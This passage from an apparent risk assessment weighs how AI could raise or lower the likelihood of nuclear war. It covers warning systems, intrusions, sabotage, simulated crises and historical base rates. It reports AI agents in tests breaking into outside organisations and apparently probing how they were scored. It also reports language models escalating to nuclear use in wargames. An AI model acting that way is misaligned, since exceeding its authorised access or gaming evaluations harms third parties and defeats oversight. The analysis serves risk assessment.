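| AI misreads warning data or gives commanders bad advice | Accident, or misuse if the deployment was reckless | Other sensors, human doubt | Yes |
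| Intrusion or false information aimed at command systems | Usually deliberate misuse | Network security, human doubt | Yes |
| AI helps a group that wants a nuclear weapon | Deliberate misuse | Getting fissile material | No |
| AI contributes to a disaster at a civil nuclear site | Deliberate misuse or accident | Guards, safety systems | No |
| AI makes a state doubt that its forces would survive a first strike | Deliberate choices by governments | The difficulty of finding hidden forces | Only if the AI is also in, or aimed at, a warning or command system |

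How an organisation divides these dangers among entries can change the score. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five has a 0.15% chance of happening within five years and that they are independent. On the UK bands, each would get a 1 for likelihood, but the chance that at least one happens is about 0.75%, which is a 2. The same beliefs would therefore produce a single 2 in a register with one broad entry and five 1s in a register with separate entries.

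### AI that misreads the warning data

The United States watches for missile launches with infrared and radar sensors, and computers already process much of the data. AI could combine the sensor readings with records of past launches and with intelligence about an adversary's readiness, but it could also misread them.

Several things have to go wrong before a misreading kills anyone. The AI tool has to report an attack that isn't happening, or make a small one look large. Other sensors and the officers on duty have to fail to expose the error. Then a leader has to believe the warning and order a launch before anyone finds the mistake. The war would count as misuse, in the broad sense used here, if the government had deployed the tool knowing it was unreliable, and as an accident if the tool failed in a way that careful testing had missed.

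Neural networks find patterns in data in ways people can't easily follow, as Messmer (2025) explains in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article in the magazine of the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House. An officer who doubts a network's conclusion may have neither the time nor the information to challenge it. There is also very little data from real nuclear crises to train on. An AI tool could therefore perform well through years of peacetime and then misread a crisis, when leaders are most ready to believe an attack is coming.

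Keeping a person in the process helps (a sceptical Soviet officer stopped a false alarm in 1983), but it doesn't always work. Messmer points out that American Patriot missile-defence systems shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were involved. These were conventional weapons, so we can't infer from them how often a human check on a nuclear warning would fail.

There is also a good case that AI could reduce nuclear risk. Messmer thinks it could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis, because it may recognise patterns faster than a human analyst and take in more of the data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) includes a more confident version of this view. It summarises a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists in Washington, where participants said that AI was already part of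 some nuclear command systems. In a background paper for the event, Austin Long of MIT accepts that AI could raise a false alarm but considers that risk "likely modest" compared with the risk of a false alarm under the present, partly automated process. He doesn't put a figure on either risk.

Long's comparison also leaves out how people would respond to the new tool. The danger from false alarms depends on how many there are and on how likely people are to act on each one. If AI halved the number of false alarms but officers trusted it enough to be twice as likely to act on each one, the danger would stay the same.

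Advising leaders is a separate use of AI with its own risks. American presidents already have a decision aid called the Black Book, a binder of reference material. Long imagines changing it in small steps, first putting the same pages on a tablet, then adding links to databases, then a system that predicts what the president is trying to find out, and finally one that recommends courses of action. Each change might be reasonable by itself, but he thinks each probably adds risk. An assessor who scored the scenario when the tool was just searchable pages would need to score it again once it began making recommendations.

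### Intrusions and false information

An attacker could also interfere with a command system from outside by corrupting its data, disrupting its communications or disabling something it relies on. For this to end in a nuclear attack, the target state would have to believe the false data or interpret the disruption as the start of a war, and then decide to fire.

An attack could lead to nuclear war even if the attacker doesn't want one. Maas and colleagues describe "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party's interference sets two nuclear powers against each other. They also warn that a state hacking a rival's conventional forces might reach equipment that the rival's nuclear forces also use. The rival could then conclude that someone was trying to disarm it. This danger varies by country. China has nuclear weapons systems that can also serve conventional purposes, whereas Britain's nuclear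 command systems support no conventional operations, so an attack on its conventional forces is less likely to be mistaken for an attack on its nuclear forces.

False information could reach a leader without anyone hacking into a system. AI-generated material has already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, according to *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary on the AI policy site AI Frontiers. Leaders in the United States and Pakistan have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. But a fake video of a missile launch would conflict with satellite and radar data, so it seems more likely to worsen a crisis than to cause a launch by itself.

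Maas and colleagues wrote that there was no evidence of states systematically using AI-enabled cyber weapons. Their chapter was written before AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into real organisations in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites.

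These cases make the early steps of the intrusion scenario more plausible. They show that an agent can enter an outside system even when nobody has told it to attack that target, so the scenario doesn't need a malicious person at the start. They also show how slowly the facts can emerge. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Leaders in a missile crisis would have far less time. According to AI Frontiers, they have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response.

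The cases provide much less evidence about the later steps. None of the known victims was a nuclear command system, and breaking into a company that does business over the internet is a poor guide to how hard it would be to enter a military network built to resist attack. An intruder would also have to cause a disruption that a government mistook for war. The incidents are a good reason to raise the estimated likelihood of attacks on connected systems around the nuclear forces, such as power grids, but a much weaker reason to raise that of a nuclear launch.

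### Stolen material and damaged reactors

A non-state group that wanted its own nuclear weapon would have to obtain fissile material, build a device and deliver it. The main barrier is the material, most of which is kept in heavily guarded buildings. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, write that a modern weapon is probably beyond such a group, but that it might manage a crude device using information that is already public. If so, an AI model that explained weapon design would add little, because the group would still lack the material.

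AI would matter more if it helped someone get past the guards. Case Lackner and Kara held meetings between nuclear security experts and AI developers in 2025, funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The participants generally agreed that AI would help most with choosing targets and planning attacks, since it can draw conclusions from more public documents than most people could read. They expected it to improve existing kinds of attack rather than create new ones, and somebody would probably still have to get inside the highest-risk sites. Some doubted that the newest models add much, because older software can also search large amounts of data.

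This is expert opinion, not a record of incidents, but it supports a lower likelihood for this scenario than publicity about chatbots and bombs might suggest. AI is also unlikely to help many more states build nuclear weapons. Long argues that AI speeds up weapon design mainly for countries with data from past nuclear tests. He names China as a possible exception, because it has the computing resources and could gain quickly if it obtained more test data.

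The scenarios also differ in severity. The Hiroshima bomb killed at least 140,000 people, and Maas and colleagues estimate that a single modern weapon could kill hundreds of thousands. A crude device would therefore probably kill fewer than the million people in the running example unless it set off a war, but it could still score 5 for severity on the UK scale.

The danger at civil nuclear sites is a release of radiation without a nuclear explosion. A saboteur could use AI to plan an attack on a power station, or an operator could rely on an AI tool that failed. In either case, radiation would escape only if the safety systems designed to contain it also failed. Case Lackner and Kara studied deliberate attacks and left out weaknesses in AI that the sites use, so their findings support a judgment about sabotage but not about accidents. They expect the nuclear industry and its regulators to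 do most of the work of prevention. AI companies can put safeguards on the models they run, but users can easily disable those on models that anyone can download.

### A state that fears for its missiles

Nuclear deterrence relies on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could be used to retaliate. States protect these weapons by hiding them, for instance in submarines. AI could make hiding them harder by guiding drones that follow submarines or by searching images for mobile launchers. A government that expected to lose its weapons in a first strike might keep them on higher alert or fire them early in a crisis.

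This scenario can unfold without a malfunction or a malicious attack. One government improves its surveillance, the other protects itself, and each step may look prudent to the people who take it. Even if the surveillance doesn't work, exaggerated claims about it could cause some of the same damage as a real breakthrough because, as Maas and colleagues point out, deterrence depends on what states believe about each other's capabilities.

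The main barrier is technical. Maas and colleagues cite an argument that there are too few reliable images of targets such as mobile launchers for AI to learn from, and that this will remain an obstacle. But an assessor can't judge likelihood from the state of the technology alone, because a frightened government may act before the technology is ready.

A state that fears losing its forces could also hand more of the launch decision to machines. The Soviet Union built Perimetr for this reason. Once leaders switched it on, it could launch the arsenal semi-automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Long suggests that a ruler who trusted neither his generals nor any successor might see AI as a modern replacement for such a system.

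### Simulated crises with AI in command

Researchers have studied what AI would do with such a decision. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

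On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Neither was shown the other's current choice. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models were given descriptions of them without numbers. The simulation also included random accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one. Only that model was told when this happened.

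In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
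| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The simulation ended in all-out war three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. Gemini chose it deliberately in the third. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. When one side took nuclear action, including threats, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

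Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a time limit, and it lost all four of those games that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different storylines, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines.

AI Frontiers describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". That figure is the share of games in which either side used a tactical nuclear weapon at least once, not the share of the models' decisions. A typical game gave both sides more than ten chances to use one.

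It is also a conditional rate. Let $D$ be the event that a state gives a language model the decision in a nuclear crisis, and let $N$ be nuclear use. Then

$$P(N)=P(N\mid D)\,P(D)+P(N\mid \text{not }D)\,P(\text{not }D)$$

The study is evidence only about $P(N\mid D)$, the chance of nuclear use ($N$) once a model is in charge ($D$). Payne writes that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions." If the chance of $D$ over five years were one in 100,000 (an invented figure), even a 95% rate of nuclear use would add less than 0.001 percentage points to the overall chance of nuclear use. The UK band for a 2 starts at 0.2%, about 200 times higher.

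The result is limited even as an estimate of $P(N\mid D)$. The states were fictional, the games had winners and losers, and some prompts included a statement that the model's opportunity might not come again. No humans played the same games. Payne does cite an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

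The study is more useful for judging AI as an adviser. A model that seemed restrained in open-ended games became far more aggressive when time was short, as it would be in a real nuclear crisis. Tests of decision aids for commanders should therefore include deadlines.

### Does AI make nuclear war more likely?

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to give AI the launch decision. It would be hard to stop an adversary from deceiving the system, and there are no past nuclear wars to train it on. Politics is the bigger obstacle, because leaders don't give up the most important decision they could face. According to the commentary, authoritarian rulers would probably be even less willing than elected ones. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. The study is good evidence of what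 China's military requests in documents outsiders can obtain, but it can't rule out a secret programme.

The commentary nevertheless concludes that AI is making nuclear war more likely, because of its effect on people. One cause is an arms race in which leaders believe that coming second means losing everything. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, but neither government would feel safe with 16% of its rival's AI capability. Another cause is miscalculation, since nobody can count an enemy's AI capabilities as they can count ships and missiles. AI also helps guide manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which sensors detect later than ordinary ones. This could leave leaders less than ten minutes to make a decision.

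Long and AI Frontiers disagree about dictators. AI Frontiers' argument that rulers won't share power covers the decisions they make while alive, but Perimetr was meant for when the leadership could no longer act. A ruler could set up such a system without giving up any power during his lifetime. AI Frontiers is probably right about nearly all governments, but its argument is weakest for an insecure regime that fears a decapitating strike, and one such regime could be enough for a catastrophe.

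The more important disagreement is over advice. According to AI Frontiers, a leader weighing a nuclear strike is very unlikely to consult an AI. But Payne reports that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring AI support for crisis decisions, and participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought such support could carry extreme risks. A president could refuse to consult a chatbot and still act on a briefing that AI had helped to write. Estimating AI's influence on the people below the leader is therefore more useful than estimating the chance that the leader hands over control.

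The roundtable did not decide whether AI makes nuclear weapons more or less dangerous overall. Its report recommends specifying the AI system, its function and the human role before judging the risk. Some uses could lower the risk. Long suggests, for example, that machine analysis of satellite images may reduce errors like the one that led to the mistaken American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Messmer adds that AI might help verify arms treaties.

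The overall effect is hard to work out, partly because AI could affect decision time in both directions. AI-guided missiles leave leaders with fewer minutes to decide, while AI early warning might restore some of that time. A panellist at the roundtable argued that delay is useful because slow human and diplomatic channels leave time for restraint. Whether better warning helps therefore depends on whether governments use the time it saves to check the alarm or to respond sooner. None of these sources estimates the size of either effect. Their disagreement is a reason to widen the range around a 2 for likelihood, but it gives little reason to raise or lower the score.

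### What the nuclear powers have promised

In late 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to initiate a nuclear launch, the clearest such promise between rivals. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

Governments have struggled to go further in 2026. In February, 35 of the 85 countries at a military AI summit in Spain signed a non-binding declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Britain and France signed, but the United States and China did not, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired the same month.

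On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were a good thing, which is much vaguer than the 2024 agreement. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summarises the declaration as covering UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, with no mention of AI.

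The three governments may have discussed something stronger. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that they were seeking an agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear use, and that no nuclear-armed state had supported a UN resolution on the subject in December 2025. Both claims need confirmation from a more reliable source than this Russian news site.

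Messmer proposes extending the 2024 agreement to all nuclear-armed states, or having each state make its own declaration if a joint one is too difficult. This would be worth having, and Long calls such agreements important but also "the lowest-hanging fruit". They rule out a machine that launches by itself, but they would do little to stop a president from firing because of a false alarm or a misunderstood intrusion. So a promise of human control is only a weak reason to rate the nuclear warning scenario as less likely.

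Advance notice of missile launches would address false alarms more directly, because officers who know that a test is coming have less reason to take it for an attack. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* explains that Russia has notification agreements with both the United States and China, but no agreement covers all three. China has resisted calls for new ones, although it voluntarily warned the United States and other countries before firing test missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

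## What the historical record says about likelihood

Nobody has attacked with a nuclear weapon since August 1945. A colleague who thinks a 2 is too high or too low for the nuclear warning scenario will probably cite those 81 years. They limit how high the probability can be, but less tightly than most people would guess.

### What 81 quiet years can show

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack is the same every year, $p$, and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through 81 years without an attack is then $(1-p)^{81}$. If $p$ were 10%, a record this quiet would have had a chance of about one in 5,000, so 10% is hard to believe. The usual convention is to reject any value of $p$ that would have given the record less than a 5% chance. Solving

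$$(1-p)^{81}=0.05$$

gives $p\approx 3.6\%$. This is the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk, and over five years it comes to about 17%.

An upper bound isn't an estimate. Laplace's rule of succession does give one, by treating every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the data come in. After $n$ years with $s$ attacks, the chance of an attack in the next year is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

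which for no attacks in 81 years is 1/83, or about 1.2%. Over five years that is about 6%.

The estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. With no data, Laplace's rule puts the chance of a nuclear attack next year at 50%, which hardly anyone believes. Statisticians often start instead from the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values of $p$ near 0 and 1. With the same 81 years of data, it gives about 0.6% a year and 3% over five years, which is level 3 on the UK bands, while Laplace's rule gives level 4.

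The table shows how probable the record would have been if the five-year risk had stood at each boundary between the UK levels.

| Five-year chance of a nuclear attack | Boundary between levels | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 and 2 | 97% |
| 1% | 2 and 3 | 85% |
| 5% | 3 and 4 | 44% |
| 25% | 4 and 5 | 0.9% |

The record is strong evidence against level 5 but can't separate levels 1 to 4. Someone who began with equal confidence in 0.2% and 5% should now favour the lower figure by only about 2.2 to 1. Waiting won't help much, because it would take about 1,500 quiet years, counting from 1945, to push the 95% bound on the five-year risk below 1%, the top of level 2. One more quiet year lowers Laplace's estimate only from 1.22% to 1.20%, so the record doesn't account for the UK government's decision to move its nuclear miscalculation entry from level 4 to level 3 between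 2025 and 2026.

The assumption of constant risk is false. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman argues that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk in the era of nuclear deterrence, but only 0.13% of the time. He still assumes a constant rate when forecasting because nobody knows when the next such month will come. He also starts the era in 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads. That shortens the record from 81 years to 71 and raises the upper bound to 4.1% a year.

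### Why AI's share is harder to estimate

These bounds cover nuclear attacks of every size and cause. The nuclear warning scenario is one kind of nuclear attack, so its past risk can't have been higher than the total risk, but the record doesn't show how much lower it was.

Counting only the years in which AI could have caused such an attack leaves very little data. Suppose that warning systems had used modern AI tools for five years without a disaster. The same calculation would then give an upper bound of 45% a year, or 95% over the next five years, which rules out almost nothing. An assessor could instead multiply the 17% bound from the longer record by AI's share of the risk. A share of one-tenth would give 1.7%, but that share would be a guess. The multiplication also assumes that AI leaves the total risk unchanged. If AI creates a new way for war to start, the decades before the tools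 existed contain no evidence about it.

Even the count of five years is invented. Specialists say that some nuclear command systems already use AI, but governments don't publish which tools they use or when they installed them. The tools also change, and a year without an incident with one model is weak evidence about its replacement, especially if the replacement is used for a different task.

Secrecy also hides failures. Andrew Bennett, writing about case studies of nuclear risk, notes that lists of close calls will stay biased and incomplete because some data are classified, so the public list can help set only a lower bound. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American destroyers forced Soviet submarines to the surface without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. The public didn't learn of the torpedoes until 2002. If an AI tool caused a similar scare this year,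 an assessor might not hear of it for decades.

### Three false alarms

Because the catastrophe has not happened, researchers study near misses, events that could have led to it but stopped short. Hellman explains the idea with the Concorde airliner, which had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire and brought the aircraft down. Concorde tyres had already failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had pierced a tank. An engineer could therefore have measured how often the early steps of the accident occurred before the crash happened.

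For the nuclear warning scenario, the closest equivalents are the Cold War's false alarms:

- On 9 November 1979, data from a training scenario got into the live computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.
- On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, a faulty computer chip made American displays show incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors again showed nothing.
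- On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. It had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the heat of launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles.

None of these incidents involved AI in the modern sense, but they are still relevant because in each one a machine gave a false warning and people had to recognize the error quickly.

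### Hellman's estimate from crises over Cuba

In 2008, Hellman published one of the first estimates of the yearly risk that nuclear deterrence might fail, in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*, after searching for earlier studies and finding none. He started with political crises instead of false alarms and, for simplicity, considered only crises over Cuba. He explains the steps in a course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

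He counted three events in 50 years that could have set off such a crisis: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, Ronald Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the later American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. That is 6% a year. One of the three did produce a crisis, so he multiplied by a third and got 2% a year. He then put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10–50%, and the chance that this use grows into full-scale war at 10–50% again:

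$$0.06\times\tfrac{1}{3}\times(0.1\text{ to }0.5)\times(0.1\text{ to }0.5)=0.0002\text{ to }0.005$$

The result is 0.02% to 0.5% a year, or about 0.1% to 2.5% over five years.

The two 10–50% ranges are the weak part of Hellman's estimate, because no crisis has ever gone that far. Hellman drew on what the participants thought in 1962. John F. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%. Hellman discounts Bundy's figure because the president's advisers didn't know about the torpedoes and gave little thought to the possibility, later confirmed, that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to go above 1%, but it doesn't establish 10% as the minimum. Using Bundy's figure for the first use of a nuclear weapon lowers the bottom of the overall range to 0.002% a year.

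Hellman calls his range a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that isn't about Cuba. That holds if the inputs are right, but they could be too high. He has since become more pessimistic. In *CMC at 60* (2022) he puts the chance that a crisis like the one in 1962 ends in full-scale nuclear war above 10%, whereas the two ranges in his earlier calculation allow anything from 1% to 25%. He now estimates the risk from all causes together at about 1% a year.

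### Barrett's estimate from false alarms

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) begins with false alarms and models a war in which the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires what it believes is a counterattack.

In the American missile warning system, a warning can go through three stages. When one kind of sensor reports a possible attack, officers hold a "missile display conference" to investigate. If a second kind of sensor also indicates an attack, they call a "threat assessment conference". If the evidence still looks strong, they brief the president in a "missile attack conference", and the president decides whether to launch. From 1977 to 1983 the United States had between 43 and 255 first-stage alarms a year, 999 in all, and either none or two second-stage alarms a year, six in all. No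 American alarm is known to have reached the third stage.

To get from alarms to wars, Barrett and colleagues multiply the rate of each kind of alarm by the chance of every further failure that a war would require, and add up the results:

$$x=\sum_i x_i\prod_j p_{ij},\qquad P=1-e^{-x}$$

Here $x_i$ is the yearly rate of one kind of false alarm, $p_{ij}$ is the chance of one of the failures that must follow it for a war to start, $x$ is the resulting rate of wars, and $P$ is the chance of at least one war in a year.

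In calm times, an alarm has to pass all three stages. During a crisis, Barrett and colleagues assume that a single first-stage alarm can reach the leaders if nobody has explained it by the time they must decide. The chance that an alarm is still unexplained by then is $e^{-w/y}$, where $w$ is the number of minutes the leaders have and $y$ is the average number of minutes it takes to explain an alarm. For Russian leaders facing what looks like a land-based missile, the most likely values are $w = 16$ and $y = 3.5$, so about 1% of alarms would remain unexplained. If the missile seems to come from a submarine near the coast, the leaders have almost no time, so nearly every alarm would remain unexplained.

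Barrett and colleagues took the yearly chance of a crisis from Hellman's work, with a range of 0 to 6% and a most likely value of 2%, and assumed that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. They ran their model 10,000 times, each time drawing every uncertain input from its range. The median risk of war was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. Crises accounted for about half of the mean risk, although with these inputs the two countries spend less than 0.2% of the time in one. When the researchers assumed that leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the median fell to 0.3%.

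The weakest input is the chance that leaders launch after a false warning has reached them. Barrett and colleagues know of one such warning, in 1995, when Russian radar operators took a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile. Russia's leaders considered a response and decided against it. The list of inputs in Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) shows what the model makes of this. For calm times, one case without a launch gives the distribution

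$$f(p)=2(1-p)$$

whose average is one in three. For crises there are no cases, so every probability from 0 to 1 counts as equally likely and the average is one in two.

These numbers reflect a lack of knowledge, and the result depends heavily on them. War in the model always requires a decision to launch, so the estimated risk is almost proportional to the probability of that decision. If leaders would launch after only 1% of such warnings, the mean would drop from 2% a year to roughly 0.05%, or about 0.25% over five years. Changing that one unobserved number moves the risk from level 4 to level 2 on the UK scale.

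| Estimate | Yearly risk | Five-year risk | UK levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 quiet years, 95% upper bound | up to 3.6% | up to 17% | 1–4 |
| 81 quiet years, Laplace's rule | 1.2% | 6% | 4 |
| Hellman (2008), full-scale war over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% | 0.1–2.5% | 1–3 |
| Barrett and colleagues, main case | 0.02–7% | 0.1–30% | 1–5 |
| Barrett and colleagues, launches only in crises | 0.001–5% | 0.005–23% | 1–4 |

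The range in the model's main case covers all five likelihood levels, so the model narrows the estimate no further than the years without nuclear war do. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their alarm rates are decades old, because NORAD has released none since the mid-1980s, and that they assume Russian systems work much like American ones. Some of their inputs probably make the estimate too high, but they also left out some routes to war, which makes it too low. They advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges than to any single value. Their median is close to Hellman's 1% a year, but this is weak confirmation because they borrowed his crisis rate and his figure covers every cause of nuclear war.

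The model is more useful for comparing measures. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Nobody knows the launch probability, but it affects both figures in about the same way, so the ratio between them is more reliable than either figure.

### Does a near miss show danger or safety?

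Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. If every toss lands flat on tails, the coin is probably weighted towards tails. But if the coin ever teeters on its edge before landing on tails, as he thinks it did in 1962, heads was a real possibility. By this reasoning, every near miss is a reason to raise the estimated likelihood of nuclear war.

Someone who runs a warning system could reply that every false alarm tests the system, and that it has passed every test. Of the 999 first-stage alarms, 993 ended at that stage and the other six ended at the next.

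Simply counting alarms can't settle this. Suppose that serious false alarms occur $\lambda$ times a year for 81 years and none leads to war. Laplace's rule gives the next alarm a chance of $1/(81\lambda+2)$ of doing so, which makes the yearly rate of wars

$$\frac{\lambda}{81\lambda+2}$$

The rate is 1.20% with one alarm a year and 1.23% with ten. More alarms mean more opportunities for war, but they are also evidence that each alarm is less dangerous, and the two effects almost cancel out. Barrett and colleagues found a weaker form of this effect: when they lowered the assumed number of alarms, the estimated risk fell proportionally less. An assessor who discovers a dozen more near misses and knows only that they ended well has therefore learned very little about the likelihood of war.

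The details of each near miss are more informative than the number of near misses. A near miss is evidence of safety if independent sensors contradicted the alarm early, several people could each have stopped the process, and the same fault never came back after repairs. It is evidence of danger if only one person's judgement prevented a catastrophe, if the remaining safeguards would have failed for the same reason, or if the outcome depended on the alarm coming at a calm moment.

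By these standards, the 1979 alarm is mostly evidence that the safeguards worked, because the sensors contradicted the computers. The 1980 alarm is too, although the fault returned within three days, which reflects poorly on the system's maintenance. The 1983 alarm is more worrying because it came at a very tense time and a lot depended on one officer, though his superiors would still have had to believe the report and order a launch. The 1962 Soviet submarine case looks worst. According to Hellman, the captain reportedly ordered the nuclear torpedo armed before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman suggests the crew had around a 25% chance of firing, partly because one of the two officers wanted to. That figure is a guess, since two officers are a tiny sample, but it's hard to argue that the case shows a safeguard working as designed.

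The same test is useful for AI tools. A tool that merged satellite and radar data into a single warning could remove the disagreement between computer and sensors that showed the 1979 alarm was false. The good record of the old safeguards would then be a poor guide to the new system's reliability, unless officers could still check each sensor separately.

### The anthropic shadow

A more radical objection is that the record would show no human extinction however dangerous the world was, because nobody would survive to record one. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, note that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, conclude that people who rely on past frequencies systematically underestimate the likelihood of catastrophes that destroy all observers, such as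 very large asteroid impacts.

Ćirković had described a simple model of the effect in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let $P$ be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some past period and $Q$ the chance that observers survive it. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in them is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening ($P$) and people have a 1% chance of surviving it ($Q$), only about 1% of the histories with survivors will include the catastrophe.

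Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this does not bias estimates from the historical record. Rose (2024) posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter, Trammell, defended its conclusion with an example. Suppose that the yearly risk of extinction is either 1/2 or 1/10 and that both are equally likely at the start. After one year of survival, the probability of the higher risk is

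$$\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.9}=\frac{5}{14}\approx 36\%$$

The estimated probability of a catastrophe has fallen from 50% by exactly as much as an estimate of the probability of rain would after a dry year. Whether the two cases can be treated alike depends on whether our own existence counts as evidence. Someone who takes it for granted learns nothing about the risk from having survived. Trammell counts it as evidence because survival is more probable when the risk is low. He accepts that a past frequency of zero is too low an estimate for something that has never happened, but the same is true of rain in a place where it has never rained. Laplace's rule addresses this in both cases by starting with a prior probability and lowering it as years pass without the event.

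Another commenter, Finnveden, objected that the answer changes if there are many inhabited planets. On one theory of how observers should reason about their place in the world, the 36% becomes 38.5%. Trammell replied that the difference comes from a separate puzzle, the Doomsday argument, in which people reason from their position among all observers who will ever live. Finnveden found this convincing, though he thought an unusual choice of which observers to count could still produce a shadow. Trammell has the stronger case, because his argument relies only on Bayes' theorem, while a shadow would require an assumption that neither of them had seen anyone defend.

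The dispute hardly matters for the nuclear warning scenario. An attack that killed one million people would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive. Even if we accept the shadow and let $Q$ be the chance that any one person survives, an attack with a true probability of 50% would appear in 49.997% of survivors' histories. A war with the same probability that killed half of humanity would appear in 33% of them. Survivors would then underestimate its probability by a factor of 1.5, which is less than the factor of five covered by a single UK likelihood level.

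## Estimating likelihood from chains of events and expert judgement

The 81 years without a nuclear attack are compatible with any likelihood score from 1 to 4, so an assessor needs other evidence to defend a 2 for the nuclear warning scenario. The assessor can break the scenario into an event chain, the sequence of steps that must all occur, and estimate the probability of each step. The assessor can also ask specialists how likely the whole scenario is. Most assessors combine event chains with expert judgement, because someone has to estimate the probability of each step.

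Neither method gives precise answers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes this as normal in risk management and compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. The engineers had no large statistical trials either. When doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to work with rough and contested estimates.

### A chain of five steps

The table breaks down one route to the nuclear warning scenario, in which an AI tool raises a false alarm. The probabilities are invented. Each is the probability of that step if all the steps above it have happened.

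| Step, within five years | First estimate | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear-armed state relies on an AI tool to interpret its warning data | 0.5 | 1 |
| The tool reports a large attack that isn't happening | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Officers and other sensors fail to expose the error in time | 0.1 | 0.2 |
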